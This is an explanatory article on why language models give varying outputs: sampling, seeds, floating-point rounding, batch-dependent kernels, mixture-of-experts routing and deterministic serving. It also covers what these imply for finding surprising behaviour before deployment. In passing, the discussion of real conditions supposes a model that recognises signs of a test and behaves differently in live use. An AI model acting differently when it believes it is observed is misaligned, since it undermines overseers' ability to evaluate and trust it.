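# Non-determinism in large language models and the discovery of unexpected behaviour in deployment

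## What does it mean to call a language model non-deterministic?

A large language model is a program that continues text. For any prompt, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, and the software around it uses those likelihoods to build a response piece by piece. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People who ask one of them the same question twice often get two different answers. Engineers call this non-determinism. *Advanced usage*, a guide for software developers from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, defines the term the same way: outputs "may differ from request to request".

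People also use the word "non-deterministic" to explain why released models sometimes show qualities that their makers did not expect. They argue that nobody can know a non-deterministic system in advance, so the surprises will appear only when the public uses it. Whether that follows depends on what exactly varies when the answers vary, and seeing this requires some knowledge of how a model produces its answers.

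### From prompt to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's example, "ChatGPT is great!", splits into six tokens, and its rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters of English. Every model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The tokens that go into the model at a given moment make up its context. They include the user's prompt, any hidden instructions from the developer, the earlier conversation, documents the software has fetched, and any part of the response that already exists.

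A forward pass is one run of the context through the network. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through one with small numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token becomes a list of numbers (a vector), and successive layers of arithmetic transform these vectors. An operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, so the final vector at the last position reflects the whole context. The network then compares this vector, h, with a learned vector w_i for each token i in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, z_i = w_i · h + b_i, where b_i is a learned constant. Logits can be negative, and their sum is not fixed.

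A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, which is set in the surrounding software, not learned in training. For example, suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 every logit doubles before the exponential, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 2 they flatten to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

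The ratio of two tokens' probabilities shows the effect of temperature more clearly: p_i / p_j = exp((z_i − z_j) / T). A token whose logit is one higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely at T = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. Changing the temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, and no probability reaches exactly zero, even for an unsuitable token.

The software then samples a token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. With the three tokens above at T = 1, a number below 0.67 gives the first token, one from 0.67 to 0.91 gives the second, and anything higher gives the third. Two independent draws from this distribution give the same token about half the time.

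How much the random draw matters depends on the consequences of the chosen token. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service agent, a program that acts on the model's output, handling a refund dispute. Four possible actions have logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1, the agent looks up the order about 64 per cent of the time and denies the request outright about 2 per cent of the time. With the same model and context, the rate of outright denial falls below 0.1 per cent at T = 0.5 and rises to about 8 per cent at T = 2.

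Developers can also exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the three-token case, k = 2 and p = 0.9 both remove the third token, which raises the probabilities of the other two to about 0.73 and 0.27.

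Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of sampling one. People usually select it by setting the temperature to zero. The sampling formula divides by the temperature and is undefined at zero, so most software treats zero as a special case that means "take the most probable token".

Chatbots don't always use greedy decoding because the text it produces tends to become repetitive, as Hydari and Iqbal note. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against deterministic decoding, credits nucleus sampling with a better match to the diversity and quality of human writing. Engineers therefore add randomness to ordinary chatbots deliberately, to improve the text.

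However the software chooses a token, it appends that token to the context before computing the probabilities for the next one. Once two runs differ at one token, their contexts differ, so every later set of probabilities may differ too. Even if the model is very confident and gives the top token a probability of 0.95 at each of 100 steps, the chance that sampling picks the top token every time is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent.

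### Seeds and shared servers

The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is completely determined by a starting number, the seed. Anyone who controls all the conditions, including the seed, can therefore repeat a sampled response exactly. Hydari and Iqbal prove this by induction. Two copies of a model that start from the same context compute the same probabilities. If they also have the same seed, they make the same draw and choose the same token, so their contexts still match at the next step. They also provide a script for trying this with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI. Both copies sample from the 50 most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.8, on an ordinary processor, and they should produce identical text.

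Commercial services have been less successful at exact repetition. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes a test in which the company requested a short news item about a journey to Mars five times, with the same seed and a temperature of zero. The five responses included four different texts, though they resembled each other far more than the unseeded responses did.

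These controls are also disappearing. OpenAI now marks the seed setting as deprecated in its developer reference. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature setting from requests unless they turn off the model's reasoning, which they cannot do on GPT-6 Astra. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, setting a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5 has produced an error since mid-2026. Cohere, a smaller developer, still offers seeds but warns that model updates may invalidate them. Many users of the leading models therefore cannot turn on greedy decoding.

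A public service also processes requests from many people together in batches, and the size of the batch can slightly change the rounding in the arithmetic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that the server is still deterministic, because exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same results. But the service is non-deterministic for each user, who controls one request and knows nothing about the others. Both descriptions are correct, because the first counts the whole set of requests as the input and the second counts only the user's own request.

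A system is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same *complete* input. For a deployed model, the complete input consists of the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the full context, the decoding settings, the state of the random number generator, and the conditions under which the hardware does its arithmetic. A user who types the same words on two days repeats at most the context, and even the context will differ if the software has added the current date or a new search result.

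### Random, unrepeatable, unpredictable

People use "non-deterministic" for at least three properties. A system has *stochastic output* if it draws its output from a probability distribution. Its *computation is non-deterministic* if the same complete input can lead to different results. It is *unpredictable* if the people concerned do not know in advance what it will do. These properties often occur together, which is presumably why people use one word for them, but each can occur without the others.

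A fair die simulated on a computer with a known seed has stochastic output but neither of the other properties. Restarting the program with that seed produces the same sequence of throws. A person watching cannot predict the next throw without working through the generator, but the odds are known, and 6,000 throws will nearly always include between 900 and 1,100 sixes.

A computation can be non-deterministic without drawing random numbers. Suppose many processor cores add numbers into one running total, each as soon as it finishes its share of the work. The computer rounds after every addition, so the order in which the cores finish can change the last digits of the sum. Running the program twice may therefore give slightly different results, even though for well-behaved data the answer is known to as many digits as anyone needs.

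The unpredictable case matters most for language models. A cryptographic hash function, of the sort that protects passwords, uses fixed rules to turn any text into a string of digits, so the same text always gives the same string. No chance is involved, but even someone who knows the rules can't tell what string a new sentence will give without computing it.

A language model under greedy decoding is in much the same position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of 20 tokens, a figure that Hydari and Iqbal give for the number of possible continuations. It is equally the number of possible prompts of that length. Under controlled conditions a greedy model has exactly one response to each of them, and no one will ever read more than a vanishing fraction. (The comparison with a hash has limits. Hash functions are built so that similar inputs give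 unrelated outputs, whereas models usually respond to similar prompts in similar ways, and a tester can learn a good deal from that.)

Even the companies' own documentation conflates repeatability with predictability. Cohere explains seeds on a page about how to get "predictable outputs". A seed makes a response repeatable, but it doesn't help anyone predict that response before the first run. Switching off the randomness would therefore not stop a model from surprising its makers. It would only guarantee that they could reproduce a surprising response once they had found it, which is useful for investigating the response but not for finding it.

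Developers can know how likely a model is to produce an output even when the output is chosen at random. The refund agent above denies about one request in fifty, and its developers can learn this before any customer complains by reading the probabilities after a single forward pass. It is harder for them to learn the rate in contexts they never thought to try.

### Is the architecture non-deterministic?

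A language model's architecture is the arrangement of the network's layers. In a standard transformer, the architecture and a finished set of weights together define a fixed function from a context to a list of logits, so the phrase "non-deterministic architecture", which is sometimes applied to language models, is usually wrong. Hydari and Iqbal call it imprecise to describe such a model as inherently stochastic, since the same model can run with greedy decoding or with sampling, and the two differ in a few lines of code outside the network.

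Dropout, mixture-of-experts routing and reasoning do not normally make a model's forward pass random, though they can appear to. Dropout switches off parts of a network at random, but engineers use it during training and normally disable it afterwards. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their sub-networks, and a calculation on the token's own vector determines which ones. Hydari and Iqbal call this "a routing decision, not a coin flip". In practice, the other requests in the batch can also affect the choice. Reasoning models generate a long passage of working before they answer, and two runs may take quite different routes to a solution. The working consists of tokens like any others, and sampling over a few thousand of them is enough to explain the different routes. Some products also search over several attempts. Both the sampling and the search happen outside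 the forward pass.

*Stochastic CHAOS* takes a seemingly opposite view, that language models are "fundamentally probabilistic generative models". This is partly right, because training fits the model to the range of ways a text might continue, and the model computes a probability distribution. Greedy decoding discards most of the information in that distribution. But a function can return probabilities without being random itself. A formula that calculates a 70 per cent chance of rain from air pressure and humidity gives the same result every time for the same readings. It is fair to call a language model probabilistic because of what its output means, while still calling the network's computation deterministic.

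OpenAI made a larger error in its 2023 seed guide by attributing the remaining differences between seeded responses to "the inherent non-determinism of our models". If Thinking Machines' account is right, the more likely source was the shared server, whose batches changed from one request to the next. The distinction matters in practice because engineers can rebuild a server but could do nothing about an inherent property of the model.

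A language model's network would itself be non-deterministic if it added noise to its own computation. Its designers might leave dropout on in normal use, add random numbers to the vectors between layers, or choose the experts at random. The same context would then produce different logits on each pass, before any decoding. This can be tested by running one context through the model twice under fixed arithmetic conditions and comparing the logits. If the logits match and the responses still differ, the randomness came from sampling. Even a noisy network would produce the same logits again if its noise came from a generator restarted with the same seed. Only physical noise, which analogue hardware might supply, would be impossible to reproduce.

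### The claim and its three parts

With these terms in place, the larger idea becomes precise enough to examine. In its full form the claim is that language models are non-deterministic, and that therefore people can discover their unexpected behaviour only by watching them in deployment, meaning real use by the public, by customers or by a developer's own staff. The "only" bundles together three claims of very different strength:

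- Nobody can know how a model will behave without running it.
- Nobody can know it without running the model a very large number of times.
- Nobody can know it without running the model in real conditions.

The claim that a model must be run to discover its behaviour means that people cannot work out that behaviour from the weights, the training data or the design. This has little to do with randomness. As the hash function shows, a deterministic system can be just as hard to predict for anyone who has not run it. The claim also doesn't imply that the model must be deployed, because a developer can run it in a laboratory on the day training ends.

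Rare behaviours can take very many runs to find. A behaviour may be rare because sampling seldom produces it, even from a prompt that testers have tried, or because the prompts that lead to it are uncommon. The second kind of rarity would remain under greedy decoding, and repeating a familiar prompt will not uncover it. In deployment, the public sends more prompts than any test team could write. But the volume of runs depends on the computing budget, and a developer can buy at least some of that volume before release.

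Only the need for real conditions suggests that deployment itself is necessary. This argument holds if live use contains something that tests lack, such as users with purposes no tester imagined, conversations that run for weeks, connections to other software, or the absence of signs that might let a model recognise a test. None of these differences depends on whether the output is random. The argument would not apply to a developer who could reproduce those conditions closely enough before release, so its strength depends on how closely tests can imitate live use.

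## Why do identical requests get different answers when sampling is switched off?

Identical requests often get different texts under greedy decoding, although it involves no random draw. This happens even when researchers run a freely available model on their own machines. The explanation begins with how computers round numbers.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the number's scale. Thinking Machines gives the example of a three-digit format, in which 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 because the exact sum, 1253.4, has too many digits to store.

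The rounding error in a floating-point addition depends on what the computer has already added. For example, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, where 1e20 means 1 followed by twenty zeros. The standard format in most programming languages keeps about 16 significant digits, and near 1e20 the numbers it can represent are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 leaves 1e20 unchanged. But 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1, because the two large numbers cancel first. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the sum.

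Less extreme numbers show the same effect. Thinking Machines took four numbers between 0.0000000001 and 1, together with their negatives, and added all eight in 10,000 random orders. The true sum is zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

Language models usually run on much coarser numbers than these. A common choice is BF16, a 16-bit format that stores only 7 binary digits after the leading 1. FP16, also a 16-bit format, stores 10, and the 32-bit FP32 stores 23. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.0043, which BF16 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 and 1 first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds to 1 again. In FP32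 both orders give the same total.

Even with this rounding, adding the same numbers in the same order always gives the same result, so rounding can explain varying responses only if something changes the order.

### What changes the order?

For years the usual explanation was that the cores of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models, add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Yuan and colleagues still explain it this way, attributing the order of summation to "thread scheduling".

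In September 2025, Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines argued that a typical forward pass in a language model contains no sum whose order depends on which GPU core finishes first. They multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, in BF16, and got exactly the same bits every time. The cores were working in parallel and the results were being rounded, but the order of addition stayed fixed. Programmers can usually give each core a whole sum of its own. Where several cores must share a sum, the software can combine their partial results in a set order with little loss of speed. Some operations in training do add numbers in an order that depends on which core finishes first.

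Later work supports Thinking Machines' diagnosis. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) accepts it, though the paper criticises their remedy. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) tested the diagnosis directly by running each text twice alone and then in a batch with others. The most probable tokens in the two solo runs matched in every valid experiment, and differences appeared only when the batch changed.

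A busy server adds new requests to the batch as they arrive and removes finished ones, so the batch size may change many times while the server generates a response of several hundred tokens. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, adapt to the batch size to keep every core busy, which often means adding the same numbers in a different order. Most standard kernels are not batch-invariant, meaning that they don't always give a request the same result when the batch size changes.

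Three operations in a transformer involve long sums:

- *Normalisation* rescales each token's vector according to its overall size, which requires adding the squares of all its entries. With a large batch, each core can take whole vectors and add each one up by itself. With a small batch some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split one vector among several cores and then add their partial sums.
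- *Matrix multiplication* produces a grid of numbers, each of which is a sum of products. Kernels normally divide the grid among the cores. When the batch is small they may also split the individual sums, or switch to hardware instructions with a different internal order of addition.
- *Attention* requires sums over all the earlier tokens. A model generating text processes only one new token per request at each step, which is too little work to fill a GPU, so the kernel often cuts the earlier tokens into sections and adds up the sections separately. The number of sections can depend on how much other work the GPU has.

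Usually only the shape of the batch matters, not what the other users have written. Gond and colleagues note that the standard matrix-multiplication kernel gives a request the same result in any position within a batch of a given size. Some changes of size also have no effect. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got exactly the same statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64, presumably because the software added the numbers in the same order for all three. Batching made no difference at any size they tried with passages of 512 tokens, but with passages of 256 tokens it altered the gap between the two highest logits at more than half of the positions. The same kind of operation on an Apple computer gave identical results whatever the batch. The lack of batch invariance therefore results from how engineers have written fast kernels, and floating-point arithmetic does not make it inevitable.

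Other things besides batch size can alter the order. Servers often save the intermediate results for a passage that many requests share, such as a developer's standing instructions, and reuse them. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that switching this reuse on changed the text of 30 to 52 per cent of greedy responses, depending on the model. Replacing the attention kernel changed 39 to 55 per cent, compared with under 1 per cent when the test was repeated with the same kernel.

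### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines tested the effect on whole responses with Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. It sent the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 different texts among the 1,000 responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. Further splits must have followed, because a single two-way split cannot produce 80 different texts. Seven successive two-way splits could produce up to 128.

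The researchers then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which made the server slower, and repeated the test. All 1,000 responses were identical. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because removing the suspected cause also removed the variation.

The experiment tested one prompt on one model, using a server the researchers controlled, but Thinking Machines names varying load as the primary reason that nearly all public services give different answers at temperature zero. Other researchers have largely adopted this view, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites it as the main source of such variation. For services such as ChatGPT, it is still only a reasonable inference, because outsiders cannot see how those companies batch requests or whether two requests run on the same type of chip.

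### How a rounding error becomes a different word

A slightly different sum in an early layer passes through the later layers and shifts the logits. Most shifts don't change which token greedy decoding picks, because the leading token is too far ahead. Suppose the top two logits differ by g and no logit moves by more than ε. In the worst case, the leader falls by ε and the runner-up rises by ε, which leaves a gap of g − 2ε. The two tokens can therefore swap places only if they were nearly tied, with g less than about 2ε.

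The measurements fit this closely. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared a batch of one with a batch of 32 at 32,640 positions in ordinary text, using a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The top token changed at 62 positions, or 0.19 per cent. The gap had been under 0.05 at all 62, although only 4.3 per cent of positions had a gap that small. In a separate comparison on the same model, the number format made a large difference, with 320 changes in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

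Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, studied five larger models answering maths and programming problems. Counting only up to the first difference in each text, they found that 0.3 to 1.3 per cent of tokens changed with the batch. In four of the models, the two competing tokens always ranked among the top three. In the fifth, a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, about a tenth of the changes involved a token from outside the top 50, so a near-tie between two leading tokens doesn't explain those cases.

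Yuan and colleagues report the next-word probabilities at a point where two runs diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" had 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64 per cent. By the softmax formula, the gap between the two words' logits was about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. Adjacent BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step in one of them would have been enough to close the gap.

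In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that models assigned to possible next words, not just the words they produced. They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on three Nvidia GPUs and one Huawei chip. They ran each test question 50 times, in batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16 filled with randomly selected exam questions. They recorded the ten highest probabilities at each step and stopped comparing once any run diverged, so that every comparison involved the same preceding text.

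Roughly 90 per cent of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 per cent over the 50 runs, and about 1 per cent varied by as much as 5 per cent. The large variations occurred where a token's probability lay between about 0.1 and 0.9, while probabilities near 0 and 1 hardly varied. The pattern was much the same on all four chips, and in versions of one model ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

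Rounding changes a token's probability most when the model is uncertain about the next word, because of how softmax converts logits into probabilities. Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. At a temperature of 1, a small change δ in one token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, so a shift of 0.1 moves a probability of 50 per cent by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99 per cent by only about 0.1. Rounding also slightly alters the odds when a chatbot samples in the ordinary way, although the random draw is then the more obvious source of variation.

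### Twelve ways to run the same test

Yuan and colleagues examined how these changes affect test scores. They ran four models on maths and programming problems with greedy decoding, in 12 configurations that combined two types of Nvidia GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They tested every configuration in BF16, FP16 and FP32. Using more GPUs also changes the order of addition, because each one computes part of a sum.

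The table gives their results for AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition. The accuracy figures are standard deviations across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. For length, the researchers calculated the standard deviation for each problem and averaged the results.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Answer length in tokens, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | about 9,190 |
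| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | about 9,350 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | about 210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | about 120 |

In FP32, all of these figures were zero. On a larger set of 500 maths problems, the text of more than 90 per cent of the first model's answers differed somewhere between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32.

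The largest figures appear in the study's summary as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens. These are standard deviations, so the best and worst configurations were further apart. But each problem on a 30-problem test is worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation of 9.15 points in accuracy is less than three problems. On the 500-problem set, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point.

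Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time required. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before the calculation. Fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers then diverged, and the method needed 34 per cent less memory than full FP32. LayerCast makes the rounding errors so small that they seldom change which token is chosen, although the order of addition can still vary.

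The studies disagree about which batch sizes cause the most variation. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation in token probabilities with small batches, whereas Fu and colleagues saw more with large ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty varied the batch size from 2 to 64 and found that the typical size of the disturbance changed by only 3 per cent. If kernels switch between a few fixed orders of addition at particular batch sizes, there may be no general trend, and each result may hold only for the software and hardware used to obtain it.

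Changes in the text can also leave average accuracy almost the same, even though some users get a different answer. Verma gave three models five sets of 200 school-level maths problems, with and without the reuse of saved results. Between 34 and 47 per cent of the texts changed, but each model's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Between 1 and 2 per cent of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar or slightly larger share went from wrong to right.

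### Why long reasoning amplifies small differences

A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before it answers, and the leading candidates for any of them may be nearly tied. As with sampling, the chance that at least one token changes grows with the length of the output. Chu and colleagues found that 0.48 per cent of tokens changed with the batch for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of maths problems. If every token had the same independent chance of changing, about 62 per cent of 100-token answers would be unchanged, but fewer than 1 per cent of 1,000-token answers would be.

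An experiment by Gond and colleagues found a similar pattern, although real near-ties are less evenly spread. They ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again on a server receiving six requests per second. Each response was 512 tokens long. The two versions of a response typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched throughout. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

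A long response is likely to change between runs because it contains many points where the leading candidates for the next token are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues describe a different process, in which rounding errors build up over the response until they change a token. Chu and colleagues looked for such a build-up and did not find one. They compared the numbers that a model stores for each earlier token with those from a deterministic reference run. The discrepancy stayed small and flat until the first changed token, then jumped at that token, by a factor of about 40 in Llama-3.1-8B.

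Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, and this affects the rest of the answer more than rounding does. In a chain of reasoning, one changed word may lead to a different method or an extra round of checking, which can change the final answer. This would explain why answer lengths varied by thousands of tokens in the two reasoning models and by a couple of hundred or fewer in the others. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens are often very close in reasoning models, which would make these changes more frequent as well as more consequential. Small differences can also grow in agents, because each action changes what the model reads next, and agents' success rates also vary between runs.

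### Mixture-of-experts routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks the few sub-networks (the experts) with the highest scores for each token. Near-ties can therefore occur inside the network as well as at its output. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can send the token through a different one, and the result may change by much more than a rounding error. A dense model uses its whole network for every token, so it has no routing choice that rounding could change.

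Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, observed these switches directly. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 maths problems in one software system, then passed the same texts through another system running the same model. About 10 per cent of the routers' choices differed, and 94 per cent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The two systems' token probabilities also differed more than twice as much as a dense model's did. Most of this excess came from routing, since it disappeared when the researchers made the second system reuse the first one's choices of expert. However, the experiment compared software systems rather than batch sizes.

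*From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (Zhu, 2026) shows that the order of addition alone can change what a model writes. For each token, DeepSeek-V4-Flash adds up the outputs of six selected experts, which it can do in 720 orders. Zhu held everything else fixed at one point in the calculation and tried every order. Swapping the first two terms makes no difference, so there were 360 distinct cases. Given a Chinese prompt meaning "a friend phoned yesterday", the model went on to write about layoffs in 202 cases, hiring in 113 and something else in 45. Zhu notes that the experiment shows what can happen, but doesn't measure how often real servers add the terms in those orders.

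Evidence that changing the batch size causes such switches in ordinary service is weaker. Verma ran one prompt in five different batch settings and repeated the series five times. One dense model produced one distinct text and another produced two, while one mixture-of-experts model produced two and another produced an average of 3.8. The models differed in many ways besides routing, and an earlier, more striking contrast had failed to replicate. Verma did not record which experts the tokens went to, and so presents the role of routing as an interpretation.

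FP32 may also help less with mixture-of-experts models. All four models in Yuan and colleagues' study were dense. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) reports that, during training, a dense model's stability depends on the amount of numerical noise, whereas a mixture-of-experts model diverges at any precision. It is not yet known whether the same is true when a finished model answers questions.

Routing could also create a dependence on other users that is unrelated to rounding. Some designs limit the number of tokens each expert can process per batch. In the image model of *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), tokens from all the images in a batch compete for this limited capacity, so an image may receive more or less processing depending on the others. When an expert is full, some of the tokens assigned to it go unprocessed, as *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) explains.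 In a language model built this way, the content of other people's requests could affect a response. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) treats this dependence as a security risk.

This mechanism became a popular explanation for GPT-4's inconsistency. *Why the API output is inconsistent*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, lists it as one of two leading theories, alongside the order of floating-point sums. The post's author was a user reporting theories, not an OpenAI engineer, and the explanation is conjecture because it assumes that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts and that its experts had limited capacity.

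Competition for places in an expert is also avoidable. The models in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) use "dropless" routing, in which an expert processes every token routed to it. The Feynman experiment gives some direct evidence against competition in at least one large system, since Qwen3-235B is a mixture of experts. Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of addition but do not add places in a full expert, so if requests had been displacing one another's tokens, some of the 1,000 responses would probably still have differed.

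## Can a deployed model be made to repeat itself, and what would that settle?

With batch-invariant kernels, engineers can make a server give the same response to the same request every time, at some cost in speed.

### How to fix the order of addition

Thinking Machines dealt separately with the three operations that contain long sums. For normalisation, the simplest fix is to have each core add up whole vectors even when the batch is so small that some cores sit idle. For matrix multiplication, the engineers divided the work the same way for every batch size, which made it about 20 per cent slower than Nvidia's standard library.

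Attention was harder to make batch-invariant, because a kernel that never split its sums would be very slow on long texts. A standard kernel chooses enough sections to keep the cores busy, then divides the earlier tokens evenly among them. Splitting 1,000 earlier tokens into four sections of 250 changes the rounding compared with two sections of 500. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each section instead of the number of sections. With a size of 256, 1,000 tokens always form three sections of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. Long texts still produce many sections for the cores to share.

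The kernel must also treat saved and new tokens as one sequence. Suppose it works in blocks of 32 tokens, and the server has saved its results for 80 tokens out of 128. Processing the two groups separately takes five blocks, three for the saved tokens and two for the 48 new ones, while processing all 128 together takes four. Thinking Machines therefore stores the new tokens' numbers alongside the saved ones before attention begins, so that the blocks always start in the same places.

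These kernels produced the 1,000 identical responses about Richard Feynman. To measure how much they slow generation, the company requested 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with an improved attention kernel took 42 seconds, about 62 per cent longer than the standard one.

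### What open serving software offers

vLLM and its rival SGLang now both include a deterministic mode, which is off by default. LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, announced its version in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). In tests of 50 trials with varying batches, the normal mode gave as many as 18 different outputs for the same prompt, and the deterministic mode always gave one.

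With the two faster attention kernels, the deterministic mode took 24 to 46 per cent longer, with an average of 34 per cent. With a third kernel, it took 45 to 55 per cent longer. LMSYS described its average as an improvement on the 62 per cent slowdown at Thinking Machines, but the comparison is rough because the LMSYS test used fewer requests and much longer responses. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and hoped to reduce the slowdown to under 20 per cent. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* gives no figure and says only that the mode "may impact performance".

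Both programs now support more models and chips. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* required Nvidia's H-series or B-series chips. The current mode, still in beta, also runs on some older Nvidia chips and on AMD and Intel hardware. Its developers have tested it on large mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1. SGLang's first version handled only dense models, but *Deterministic Inference* now includes a mixture-of-experts example.

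Different chips do not necessarily produce the same text. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, results repeat only on the same hardware and the same version of the software. A response that an Nvidia server repeats exactly may therefore differ on an AMD server, or on the original server after an upgrade.

Independent tests have also found failures. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, ran vLLM's first version on their own machines and found that none of the small models they tested was batch-invariant, although they did not test the model that vLLM's developers had used. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, the blogger monishver11 describes one of vLLM's own tests of batch invariance, which failed intermittently on Nvidia's L4 chips and passed on other hardware. An operator who depends on exact repetition would need to check it on the machines that will serve the model.

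### What commercial services promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not promise their customers exact repetition. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes the seed, now deprecated, as a "best effort" and adds that "Determinism is not guaranteed". OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* had told developers that responses would "mostly be identical" if the seed, settings and system fingerprint all matched. The fingerprint is a code returned with each response that identifies the configuration of OpenAI's servers. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, written for customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, called some variation "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint matched. OpenAI has also deprecated the fingerprint, and without it, a developer whose results suddenly change has more trouble telling whether OpenAI has altered its servers.

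According to OpenAI, developers who use the GPT-6 models with reasoning switched on can't request token probabilities either. They have to estimate the chance of an unwanted action by sending the request many times, whereas the makers of the refund agent could read it directly from the token probabilities.

Anthropic told developers in 2025 that even at a temperature of zero, results "will not be fully deterministic". Users of its newer models often cannot set the temperature to zero. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, states in *Claude Fable 5.1* that the model requires a temperature of 1 or no temperature setting. Anthropic's *Release notes* imply that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, still accepted other temperatures in late 2026.

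Google's seed setting is similar to OpenAI's. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that a model with a fixed seed makes a "best effort" to repeat its response, but that this is not guaranteed. A 2025 edition described responses at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic".

These limits apply to customers. A provider controls its own servers, so it could run a batch-invariant copy of a model for its own investigations while serving the public from faster machines. But the copy would exactly reproduce a public response only if the public server had used the same arithmetic.

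### What exact repetition is good for

Suppose a chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice. If the operator runs a batch-invariant server and has recorded the complete input, including the seed, its engineers can generate the same advice again. They can then inspect the probabilities at each token and see where the response went wrong. On an ordinary server, they might send the prompt hundreds of times without getting the same advice.

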